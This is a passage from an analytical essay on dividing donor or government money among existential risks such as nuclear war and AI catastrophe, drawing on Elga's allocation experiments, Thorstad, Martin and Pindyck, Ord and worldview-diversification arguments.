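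Participants divided the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which here ranges from 0, when all the money goes to one risk, to about 1.1, when it is split equally among three. The best allocations averaged 0.83, and the participants' allocations averaged 1.03. The comparison appears to use the average answer to each problem, and averages look more even than individual answers, so the real tendency to divide money too evenly may be somewhat weaker.

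Participants rightly gave more money to the risks that money could reduce most. Their main mistake was giving too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple formula with separate weights for these two considerations. Baseline survival had a weight of 3.63 in the best allocations but only 0.97 in the participants' allocations, while the weights for addressability were much closer, at 2.98 and 2.39. The participants don't seem to have thought the task was to maximize the sum of the survival probabilities. Anyone doing that would have put all the money on the most addressable risk, and a model that assumed this fitted the answers badly.

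The second experiment, in January 2024, gave the same 120 problems to new participants in different words. One group of 797 saw how much the budget would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of the disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding it, which left them much less arithmetic to do. Neither wording helped, as the average answers still departed from the best allocations and correlated strongly with those in the first experiment, at 0.83 and 0.90. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59% of those recruited for that group are missing from the results, compared with about a third for the other wording. Even those who remained did no better. The two experiments included 2,072 people in total.

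Three shares of a fixed budget always average one third, so the test showing identical average allocations between the wordings adds no information. The researchers also ran a regression designed for shares of a fixed total, which is more informative, and found no significant effect of wording.

Elga and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to show decision-makers a list of projects with each one's risk reduction per dollar. Such a list works for groceries, where shoppers can compare prices per ounce. For existential risks, they suggest showing plans for the whole budget, each labelled with its effect on overall risk. The donor would then see that total survival is 88.43% if $10 million goes to the nuclear measure and 88.48% if it goes to the crisis-communication programme, and would not have to combine any probabilities.

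The advice is sensible, though the experiments did not test this format. The participants were also members of the public, and the researchers want the results repeated with policymakers. Another weakness is that the experiments assumed constant returns, whereas the first million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. Some of the participants' even spreading of money would therefore be less of a mistake in real life than in the experiments.

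### Whether simple addition is good enough

When Elga summarised the study on the EA Forum, a commenter called Vasco objected that its risks were nothing like real ones. The study's example problem gave three disasters probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity with a 0.08% chance of surviving all of them. Vasco put the probability of near-term human survival close to 100% and argued that an evaluator can then add the reductions. Adding works even for two risks of up to 10% each, because 1 − *N* and 1 − *A* are then both at least 0.9 and the term *na* is negligible for any modest budget.

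Elga replied by comparing two measures that each raise the probability of surviving one risk by the same small amount. If the survival probabilities are 90% and 99%, the measure aimed at the more dangerous risk raises total survival by 10% more than the other measure does. If the lower probability is 80% instead, it raises total survival by about 24% more. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when survival probabilities are above 90%.

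For two risks, the correction for overlap matters little. The running example is right at Vasco's limit, and addition overstates the programme's value by 8%. An estimate of a hotline's effect on nuclear risk to within 8% would be extraordinarily accurate, so better estimates of *n* and *a* deserve far more effort than the correction does. Engineers make the same approximation. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Combining and Portraying Risks* (2019), part of US guidance on dam safety, describes it as common practice to add the risks of the separate ways a dam could fail and ignore their overlap, even though they usually do overlap.

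However, the approximation gets worse as the number of risks grows. If humanity faced five independent existential risks of 10% each, a small reduction in one would raise the total chance of survival by only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of that reduction. Adding up reductions would then overstate the gain by about half, even though no single risk exceeded Vasco's limit. An evaluator therefore has to consider the total of the other risks.

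People can also misjudge small risks that recur. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which wiped out their bonus and ended their earnings. If the three levels came up equally often, someone who never paid to reduce the risk would have had well under a 1% chance of lasting all 100 rounds. In each round, participants could pay to halve the risk, or pay more to halve it again. They spent too much on the smaller risks and too little on the larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. This supports the finding that people neglect the largest risks, at probabilities much less extreme than those in Elga's illustration.

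### A small risk before a large one

The correction matters most to people who think one of the risks is very large. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a biological catastrophe in 2030 and, if humanity survives that, a 99% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2040. Humanity survives both with probability 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%. Eliminating the biological risk raises this to 1%, a gain of a hundredth of a percentage point. If there were no AI risk, eliminating the biological risk would raise survival from 99% to 100%, a gain a hundred times as large. The people saved in 2030 would still benefit from ten more years of life, but someone who counts only survival through the whole period gives that benefit no weight.

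The main reason to fund the crisis-communication programme also depends on the level of AI risk. In the running example, about two thirds of the programme's gain in survival comes from lower nuclear risk. Now suppose AI risk is 90% and the programme cuts it to 89.9%, with the same effect on nuclear risk as before. The gain falls to 0.118 points, and more than four fifths of it comes from AI. A donor this pessimistic about AI should treat the programme mainly as an AI measure and give little credit to specialist nuclear measures, since the 0.25-point nuclear measure would add just 0.025 points to survival.

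As Elga noted on the forum, the philosopher Toby Ord had already discussed this in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. Ord observed that the value of reducing one risk depends on the others, but that this dependence hardly matters when every risk is close to zero. Ord's measure of a problem's importance is based on the same idea. *A critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in an effective altruism "red team" exercise, quotes Ord as saying that the importance of an existential risk is usually "the amount it contributes to total [existential] risk".

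That contribution is the amount by which total risk would fall if the one risk disappeared, and it is not proportional to the risk's probability. In the high-risk version of the example, AI risk is 50% and nuclear risk is 20%, so AI risk is 2.5 times as probable. But removing AI risk would raise survival from 40% to 80%, while removing nuclear risk would raise it only to 50%, so by this measure AI risk is four times as important. The two contributions add up to 50 percentage points, less than the total risk of 60%, because both catastrophes would happen in 10% of futures, where removing only one risk would not help.

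Ord then introduces a "Principle of Proportionality". If several risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. In the running example, removing nuclear risk would add 1.8 points to survival and removing AI risk would add 9.8, so about 84% of the resources would go to AI. The critique praises Ord's mathematics of combined risks but objects to this principle. Ord credits it to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose article states it as a conjecture without proof. The critique also doubts that the risks are equally tractable, since scientists understand pandemics far better than they understand how to align advanced AI.

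Ord applies proportional spending to the whole world's resources, and at that scale returns surely diminish. A donor with $10 million can take the world's spending as given and look for the largest gap, so the advice to put everything into one risk is consistent with proportional spending worldwide. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, records Ord's view that individuals and small groups will probably do best by concentrating on a single risk. The notes also describe checking the independence assumption by repeating the calculation with the risks fully correlated and then fully anti-correlated.

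### Risk that continues after this century

So far the calculation has treated humanity as safe after the end of the period. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this ignores most of the risk. Reducing one danger this century leads to a long future only if humanity also survives all later dangers.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works this out with a simple model from Ord. Every century has the same value *v* and the same probability *r* of extinction, and extinction ends all value. If humanity survives this century, which has probability 1 − *r*, it gains *v* and its future has the same expected value *V* as before. So *V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The whole expected future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

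Surviving this century is worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is less when the continuing risk *r* is higher. Halving this century's risk, however, is worth half a century's value, or *v*/2, whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, because the absolute reduction is ten times larger at 20% but survival is worth a tenth as much.

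If the fixed period in the running example is a century, the value of the programme's 0.278-point gain in survival can vary widely with how dangerous later centuries are.

| Risk in each later century | Value of surviving this century | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8%, the same as now | 8.5 centuries | 0.024 centuries |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 0.28 centuries |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 2.8 centuries |
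| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 28 centuries |

Next to these differences, the 8% error from adding the two reductions is trivial.

Thorstad applies the argument to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk in every century by 1% of its level, with 10 billion people living on Earth for a million years. On their highest estimate of the risk, this would save a year of life for about 13 cents. When Thorstad assumes a total existential risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250, which is worse than the roughly $100 per year of life that Thorstad takes as a benchmark for the best global health charities. Almost all of the increase comes from danger in later centuries. Within any one century, Thorstad adds the risks of biological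 and other catastrophes together, assuming that the two will not happen in the same century.

Thorstad argues that, contrary to a common assumption, pessimism about existential risk may weaken the case for reducing it, unless pessimists also believe in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity will soon leave behind. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend has good reason to spend heavily on survival. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left. In Thorstad's calculations, if risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 centuries.

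Thorstad doubts that the drop in risk will happen. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how wisdom would cut risk by the huge factor required. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a technology for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also direct them towards it.

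Critics reply that a future with very low risk can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that humanity will never bring the risk close to zero. The table supports this reply. If there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 11.8% per century and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01%, the programme's expected value is about 0.30 centuries, almost 13 times its value if the risk were certain to stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk may be much lower than pessimists assume. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought that a commonly used figure of 0.1% per year was at least ten times too high. Neither reply shows that the risk will fall, but together they make it hard to be confident that the future is worth only a few centuries.

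The dispute matters little to the choice between the crisis-communication programme and the specialist nuclear measure. Both work by raising the chance of surviving this century, so danger in later centuries changes their value in the same proportion, and the programme keeps its lead of 0.278 points to 0.225. Later centuries could alter the ranking only if one measure kept working longer than the other. In Thorstad's simple model, with risk constant at 11.8%, a programme that repeated its gain in survival in the next century would be worth a little less than twice as much. The dispute matters far more to a donor choosing between the programme and malaria nets.

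## The case for judging whole sets of measures together

Total survival probability doesn't account for catastrophes that humanity survives. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that valuing protection against each of these separately and adding up the results gives too high a total, even though each catastrophe does separate harm. They treat catastrophes as events that can happen repeatedly, each time permanently lowering people's consumption of goods and services. Society pays for all its protection out of the same income, so the value of one measure depends on which others it buys. Martin and Pindyck therefore compare whole packages of measures.

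### Two catastrophes in the simplest case

Willingness to pay is the largest share of consumption that society would give up, now and in the future, to remove a danger. It measures the benefit of removing the danger, whatever the cost. Relative risk aversion describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income; at 2, it is worth four times as much, and at 4, sixteen times. Economists who study financial markets and the wider economy usually put it between 2 and 5.

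In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society averts them. We can treat them as a nuclear war and an AI disaster, both survivable. Each halves consumption, so both together leave a quarter of it. With risk aversion of 2, the utility of consuming an amount *C* is −1/*C*, and welfare is utility today plus utility at the future date. Consumption today is 1, so doing nothing gives a welfare of −1 − 4 = −5.

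Averting only the war would raise welfare to −1 − 2 = −3 if it cost nothing. Giving up 40% of consumption in both periods would return welfare to −3/0.6 = −5, so averting the war is worth 40% of consumption. Averting only the AI disaster is also worth 40%. Averting both would raise welfare to −2, and giving up 60% of consumption would return it to −5, so averting both is worth 60%, not the 80% found by adding the separate values. Once society has given up 40% to avert the war, it has 60% left, and protection against the AI disaster is worth a third of that.

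Suppose a dual-risk measure would avert both catastrophes for 70% of consumption. An analyst who added 40% and 40% would approve it. But society would have 30% of its consumption left in both periods, and would be worse off than if it had done nothing and suffered both catastrophes. The table compares this measure with specialist measures that cost 35% each.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
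|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one catastrophe for 35% | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both with two specialist measures | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |
| Avert both with one measure for 70% | 0.3 | 0.3 | −6.67 |

Each specialist measure costs less than the 40% of consumption it is worth on its own, yet society is best off buying only one. Once the war is averted, protection against the AI disaster is worth a third of remaining consumption, slightly less than the 35% it costs. A dual-risk measure would have to cost less than about 57% to be a better choice than a single specialist measure.

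### Why the values do not add

In the full model, each type of catastrophe arrives at random with a constant average frequency. With risk aversion of 2, welfare is −1/*D*, where *D* falls as catastrophes become more frequent or more damaging. Martin and Pindyck assume that consumption grows by 2% a year and that people discount future utility by 2% a year, so *D* would be 0.04 without catastrophes. The seven types of catastrophe they consider reduce *D* to 0.02644.

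Each type of catastrophe lowers *D* by a fixed amount. Averting a "mega-virus", a pandemic like the 1918 flu, would raise *D* by 0.005, and averting nuclear terrorism would raise it by 0.0025. Averting both would raise it by 0.0075, the sum of the two. Willingness to pay, however, depends on the proportional change in *D*. For averting the virus alone, willingness to pay is 1 − 0.02644/0.03144, or 15.9% of consumption. If society had already averted the other six catastrophes, *D* would be 0.035, and willingness to pay for the same 0.005 increase would be only 12.5%.

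| Catastrophe | Cost of averting it | Value at risk aversion 2 | Avert it? | Value at risk aversion 4 | Avert it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
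| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |
| Sum of the separate values | | 46.3% | | 90.7% | |
| Value of averting all seven | | 33.9% | | 44.2% | |

To find the best package, Martin and Pindyck convert benefits and costs into utility. With risk aversion of 2, a benefit worth a share *w* of consumption becomes *B* = 1/(1 − *w*) − 1, and a cost of a share *τ* becomes *K* = 1/(1 − *τ*) − 1. The best package has the highest value of:

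(1 + the sum of its *B*s) ÷ (the product of its (1 + *K*)s)

They summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Under this rule, another measure is worth adding only if its ratio of *B* to *K* is greater than 1 plus the sum of the *B*s already in the package. With risk aversion of 2, the ratio for averting a climate catastrophe is about 1.2. The best package already averts five catastrophes, which raises the threshold to 1.45, so society should not avert the climate catastrophe as well, even though doing so is worth 4.8% of consumption and costs 4%.

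With risk aversion of 4, the package includes averting the climate catastrophe but no longer includes averting bioterrorism or storms. In the model, a climate catastrophe occurs about once every 250 years, with an average loss of 20% of consumption, and a bioterrorist attack occurs about once every 25 years, with an average loss of 3%. Higher risk aversion gives more weight to severe losses, even rare ones.

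Under the ordinary rule of averting every catastrophe when the benefit exceeds the cost, society would avert all seven at either level of risk aversion. On the figures in the table, this mistake would be as bad as permanently losing about 0.9% of consumption at risk aversion 2 and 1.9% at risk aversion 4. That loss is large, but averting all seven would still be far better than averting none.

Choosing measures one at a time can also miss the best combination. Martin and Pindyck give an example in which averting one large catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A government that could avert only one should choose the large catastrophe. But the best package averts only the two smaller ones, and a government that started with the best single measure and kept adding to it would never reach that package.

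### One measure against two types of catastrophe

The model can also handle a measure that works against related catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be their arrival rates, the average number of each per year. Suppose a measure prevents a share *p*₁ of the nuclear attacks and a share *p*₂ of the biological ones. Martin and Pindyck split each type into the attacks that the measure would prevent and those it would not, and then bundle all the preventable attacks into a single new type with the arrival rate:

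λ₁*p*₁ + λ₂*p*₂

The new type includes nuclear and biological attacks in proportion to how many of each the measure prevents, and each kind of attack keeps its own distribution of damage. The measure eliminates this type, so the analyst can compare the measure with others in the usual way, counting each prevented attack and the cost of the measure only once.

The crisis-communication programme fits this scheme if both catastrophes are survivable. It prevents about a tenth of nuclear catastrophes and a hundredth of AI catastrophes. If we treat the starting risks of 2% and 10% as approximate arrival rates over the period, the bundled type, made up of the catastrophes the programme prevents, has an arrival rate of 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.003, and two thirds of these catastrophes are nuclear. This is the raw sum of 0.3 percentage points, with no deduction for futures in which both catastrophes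 would have happened. The interaction between the two risks instead affects how much the damage from each matters.

Judging measures together also shows that a second effect can be worth adding to a measure even when it would not justify a separate one. With risk aversion of 4, averting bioterrorism is worth 7.9% of consumption on its own, but only about 1.9% given everything else in the best package. A separate measure against it is therefore not worth its 3% cost. But the cost estimates for nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism both include surveillance and intelligence, which one programme might share. If a measure against nuclear terrorism could also avert bioterrorism for an extra 1% of consumption, society should pay for the extension.

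### How an AI disaster changes the value of preventing a war

For existential catastrophes, the survival formula makes preventing a nuclear war worth less as AI risk rises. For survivable catastrophes, preventing the war is worth more as AI risk rises if risk aversion is greater than 1. In the two-catastrophe example, averting the war is worth 40% of consumption if the AI disaster is also coming and 33% if it isn't.

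An AI disaster that humanity survives has two opposite effects on the value of preventing a war. People have less for a war to destroy, but they are poorer, so each unit of consumption they lose hurts more. With risk aversion of 1 the effects cancel out, and above 1 the second is larger, so preventing the war is worth more. For example, with risk aversion of 2, a war that halves consumption from 1 to 0.5 lowers utility by 1, from −1 to −2. If an AI disaster has already halved consumption, a war that halves it again lowers utility by 2, from −2 to −4.

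Consider a nuclear war that halves consumption but that humanity survives. The value of preventing it depends heavily on what kind of AI catastrophe might happen in the same period. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%.

| If an AI catastrophe happens, it | Expected loss of utility from the war |
|---|---|
| Has no effect on consumption | 1.0 |
| Halves consumption | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 |
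| Leaves a quarter of consumption | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 |
| Kills everyone | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

Preventing the war becomes more valuable as the AI catastrophe gets worse, unless nobody survives to suffer from the war. Two evaluators who agree on a 10% AI risk can therefore adjust the value of the same nuclear measure in opposite directions if they disagree about how severe the catastrophe would be. If half of AI catastrophes would halve consumption and half would kill everyone, the adjustments would cancel out.

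If every nuclear war is survivable, the survival formula's small deduction for nuclear risk disappears, and the programme's reduction in AI risk adds the full 0.1 points to survival. The reduction in nuclear risk adds nothing to survival, so the evaluator has to value it by the damage it prevents.

### Large policies and small grants

These interactions matter for policies that cost or save a noticeable share of a society's consumption. Examples might include a treaty that slowed AI development worldwide and full inspection of the shipping containers entering the United States, which Martin and Pindyck include in their 3% cost of averting nuclear terrorism. They accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for small projects such as a dam, provided there aren't too many, because many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. If averting each of a long list of catastrophes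 were worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, society should avert 17 of them with risk aversion of 2, but only six with risk aversion of 4.

A $10 million grant is about a ten-millionth of the world's annual output. Even if the programme's nuclear and AI effects were each worth 0.01% of world consumption, adding them would overstate their joint value by only about 0.01%, so the donor can simply add them. But the value of each reduction still depends on other dangers. If governments leave a large survivable risk unaddressed, even a small reduction in another survivable risk becomes more valuable, so the donor's baseline should include the dangers nobody else is dealing with.

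Martin and Pindyck call their numbers rough and the estimates for terrorism and pandemics subjective. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged a 2004 estimate of about 50% over ten years in the United States with other estimates of around 5%. No such attack happened in the following ten years, which is some reason to prefer the lower figure. Their model holds the risk of a climate catastrophe constant, though they concede that it probably rises over time. They also concede that their list may be missing important dangers. Their calculations leave out nuclear war, which they say could happen more than once, along with other catastrophes they consider much less likely. AI isn't on the list either, so their results cannot be used to rank nuclear and AI measures.

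The results also depend on how the model represents costs. If protection slowed economic growth instead of taking a fixed share of consumption, analysts could judge each measure separately again, but Martin and Pindyck consider that assumption less realistic. Existential risk poses a more serious problem. With risk aversion above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the model would treat extinction as infinitely bad, and it gives no finite answer if extremely severe losses are too likely.

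Tsur and Zemel (2016), in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, extended the model to protection that builds up gradually. Society spends a little each year to change something that determines the danger, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere or the state of medical knowledge, so each year's decision is small even if the total effort is large. The best long-run policy may be to eliminate a threat, reduce it partly or ignore it, depending on the damage, the discount rate and how quickly the danger fades on its own. This is closer to how a government would run a crisis-communication programme, which it can expand or cut each year. Threats still need to be considered together, because spending on all of them comes out of the same income.

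Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, added catastrophes that kill people. They considered pandemics alongside severe economic contractions, using estimates of what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. In their lower-risk scenario, with risk aversion of 3, averting pandemics is worth about 10% of consumption and averting contractions about 23%. They prove that the joint value must be less than the sum of the two values minus their product, which is about 31% here. The threat of contractions accounts for around 40% of the value of averting pandemics. The earlier rule for choosing the best package no longer works once deaths are included, so analysts must calculate welfare directly for every combination of measures.

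In this model, the threat of pandemics also raises the value of preventing contractions, which seems to conflict with the idea that deaths leave fewer people to benefit. This happens because Martin and Pindyck assume that a dead person's wealth keeps some social value, for example because heirs receive it. With risk aversion of 2 and their usual value for a life, a given percentage fall in consumption counts eight times as much for each person who has died as for each survivor. If the calculation left out the dead, pandemics would lower the value of preventing contractions. The assumption may be defensible for a pandemic that kills 4% of the population, but it cannot extend to human extinction, which would leave no heirs.

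## The case for measures that hold up under several worldviews

Donors and governments have to act while informed people disagree about which risk is larger. If AI risk is 90% instead of 10%, the crisis-communication programme keeps about two fifths of its effect on survival, while the specialist nuclear measure keeps only a ninth. A donor who cannot tell which AI figure is more accurate may prefer the programme because it stays useful either way. People with different worldviews can also support it without first resolving their disagreement.

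A donor could defend this preference on grounds of diminishing returns, aversion to risk or ambiguity, fairness between worldviews, or distrust of every available model. These grounds make different assumptions, but under each of them a dual-risk measure has to beat the best way of splitting the same money between specialist measures.

### A dual-risk measure against a split budget

Suppose one of the two risks is far larger than the other and nobody knows which. A specialist AI measure scores 10 if AI is the dominant risk and 0 if nuclear war is. A specialist nuclear measure has the opposite scores, and a dual-risk measure scores 4 either way. Each measure would use the whole budget, and returns are constant, so half the money buys half the score. In the table, regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same situation.

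| Use of the budget | AI dominates | Nuclear war dominates | Worst case | Largest regret | Expected score if AI has a 70% chance of dominating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI measure | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Specialist nuclear measure | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Dual-risk measure | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Half on each specialist measure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The dual-risk measure has a better worst case than either specialist measure alone. But splitting the budget equally between the two specialist measures gives a value of 5 whichever risk dominates. A donor content with 4 either way could spend 40% of the budget on each and keep the remaining 20%.

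A general test is to divide each of the dual-risk measure's effects by what a specialist measure would achieve with the whole budget, then add the two fractions. If the sum is below 1, some split of the budget between the two specialist measures does better on both risks. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. For the crisis-communication programme, the nuclear fraction is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, so a split can match both effects only if $10 million spent on a specialist AI measure would cut AI risk by at least 0.5 points.

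Someone who maximises expected value, with constant returns, places no extra value on robustness itself. If AI has probability *p* of being the dominant risk, the specialist measures have expected scores of 10*p* and 10(1 − *p*). A dual-risk measure that scored 6 either way would be the best choice whenever *p* was between 40% and 60%, but only because its expected score would be the highest. If *p* were 50%, a measure that scored 12 in one case and 0 in the other would be worth just as much.

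The same holds when the uncertainty is about values. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor choosing between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. The donor has 60% confidence in a moral theory that values a dollar for deworming five times as highly as one for soup kitchens, and 40% confidence in a theory that reverses the ratio. If *d* percent of the money goes to deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8*d*. Splitting the money 60–40 gives 308, while giving everything to deworming gives 340.

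### Diminishing returns

Spreading money across worldviews can raise expected value when each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) made this argument for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field such as AI risk, and that beyond this, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. In an example with ten worldviews, a tenth of the budget achieves 5 units under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting the whole budget into the best one achieves 10 units, since ten times the money only doubles the result, while spreading it evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

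The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy used a gentler curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2021, where ten times the money achieves about 4.2 times as much. On that curve, concentrating on the best worldview achieves 21, while an even spread still achieves 14. The ideal plan would put about 89% of the money into the best worldview and share the rest among the other nine.

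Diminishing returns can also justify including a dual-risk measure in a portfolio. Suppose each measure's score rises with the square root of the money spent on it, and the two risks are equally likely to dominate. Splitting the budget equally between the two specialist measures now scores 7.1 whichever risk dominates, while spending it all on the dual-risk measure scores 4, a wider gap than before. But the best plan spends 38% on each specialist measure and 24% on the dual-risk measure, and scores 8.1 whichever risk dominates. The dual-risk measure gets a share because the first dollars spent on it are productive. A second AI measure that scored 8 if AI dominated and 0 otherwise would get the same share, provided that spending on one AI measure didn't reduce the returns on the other.

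This reason applies mainly to large funders. Karnofsky did not think diversification made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving's current policy statement, *Worldview Diversification*, also accepts that smaller donors may do better to focus on one area. A single $10 million grant is too small for returns within either field to change much as the donor spends it.

### Ord's proportionality principle

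Ord's principle of dividing the world's resources by each risk's contribution to the total also depends on diminishing returns. The supporting argument starts from ignorance about difficulty. Suppose we know only that a problem will cost somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion to solve. A post from the Global Priorities Project suggests spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the cost is as likely to fall between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. If *x* is the lowest plausible cost and *y* the highest, then:

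chance of success with total spending *z* = log(*z*/*x*) ÷ log(*y*/*x*)

Here, each doubling of spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, so an extra dollar is worth half as much once spending has doubled.

Now take two such problems with the same range of plausible costs. Suppose solving them would bring benefits *B*₁ and *B*₂, and the world spends *z*₁ and *z*₂ on them. An extra dollar is then worth *B*₁/*z*₁ on the first and *B*₂/*z*₂ on the second, apart from a factor common to both. The best plan makes these values equal, because otherwise moving a dollar from one problem to the other would help. They are equal when spending is proportional to benefit, so the conjecture in Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* follows in this simple case.

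Critics of the principle think we know at least a little about tractability, and even a little knowledge changes the answer a good deal. If each doubling of spending cut AI risk by only a fifth of the percentage by which it cut nuclear risk, AI should receive about 52% of the money, not the 84% that the principle gives it in the running example. If tractability is equal but returns diminish more slowly, as in the curve Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, about 99% should go to AI. Cotton-Barratt warns that logarithmic returns are a poor guide near the beginning or end of a field's development, and AI safety may still be near the beginning.

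Timing is another reason to depart from strict proportions. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should favour risks that might come early, partly because more people will probably work on later risks before they arrive. Nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe this year, so this may raise their share, but the same argument applies to AI for anyone who expects dangerous AI very soon.

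The principle divides money between risks, but a dual-risk measure reduces both. A planner who entered the programme's $10 million under both nuclear and AI spending would count $20 million in total. Splitting the cost in proportion to how much the programme improves survival by reducing each risk avoids this, and would put about $6.5 million under nuclear risk and $3.5 million under AI risk.

### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

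A risk-averse donor accepts a lower average result in exchange for less variation. An ambiguity-averse donor dislikes bets with unknown odds, and may judge every option by the least favourable odds that seem plausible. Either donor could reasonably prefer a steady 4 to a gamble between 10 and 0, but has no reason to prefer the 4 to the split, which scores higher whichever risk dominates.

It is also unclear whether philanthropists should be risk-averse. Karnofsky points out that investors diversify partly because they can go bankrupt, while donors face no comparable consequence if their grants achieve nothing. Coefficient Giving still holds this view and concludes that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors.

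Donors who fear a terrible outcome for the world have a reason to fund protection against catastrophe, whether through dual-risk or specialist measures, but those who fear making no difference have a reason to avoid both kinds of measure. The crisis-communication programme has less than a 0.3% chance of changing whether humanity survives, and acting on a second risk hardly improves that chance.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, built this second attitude into the model behind its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026. Its *Methodology* describes risk profiles that lower a charitable fund's score if the fund might achieve nothing or do harm. Another profile counts most simulated results in full but discounts the best 2.5%. If each simulation were one possible future, all of the programme's effect on survival would fall within that discounted 2.5%. The organisation's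 *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* reports that even slight risk aversion can change the results dramatically and tends to favour global health and animal welfare. Risk aversion may therefore be a stronger argument for global health work such as malaria nets than for the dual-risk measure.

### Fair shares among worldviews

Coefficient Giving divides its money among four worldviews, which emphasise global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. It now does so mainly because it doubts that any neutral scale can compare their values, and it sets each share largely by how credible it finds the worldview. It calls this position controversial and accepts that its grants will not maximise impact by any single standard. In 2016, Karnofsky put the expected-value argument first and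 treated incomparable values as a complication.

In his second argument, Karnofsky imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would fund everyone's best causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The lucky person would lose perhaps half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, while the others would gain far more. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, by Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings.

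Philosophers have tried to turn the idea into a decision rule. In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates for each moral theory vote on what to do. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a market instead. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the donor's money equal to the donor's confidence in the theory, and the representatives may trade. They make a deal only if each prefers it to spending their share alone. If several deals are possible, they choose the one that maximises the product of their gains, a solution from the mathematician John Nash. Multiplying one theory's values by ten doesn't change the choice, so the whole budget doesn't go to one theory just because the stakes are astronomical under it.

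If we have equal confidence in each view, the representatives in the test already have 5 each without a deal, so they would reject a dual-risk measure that offered 4.

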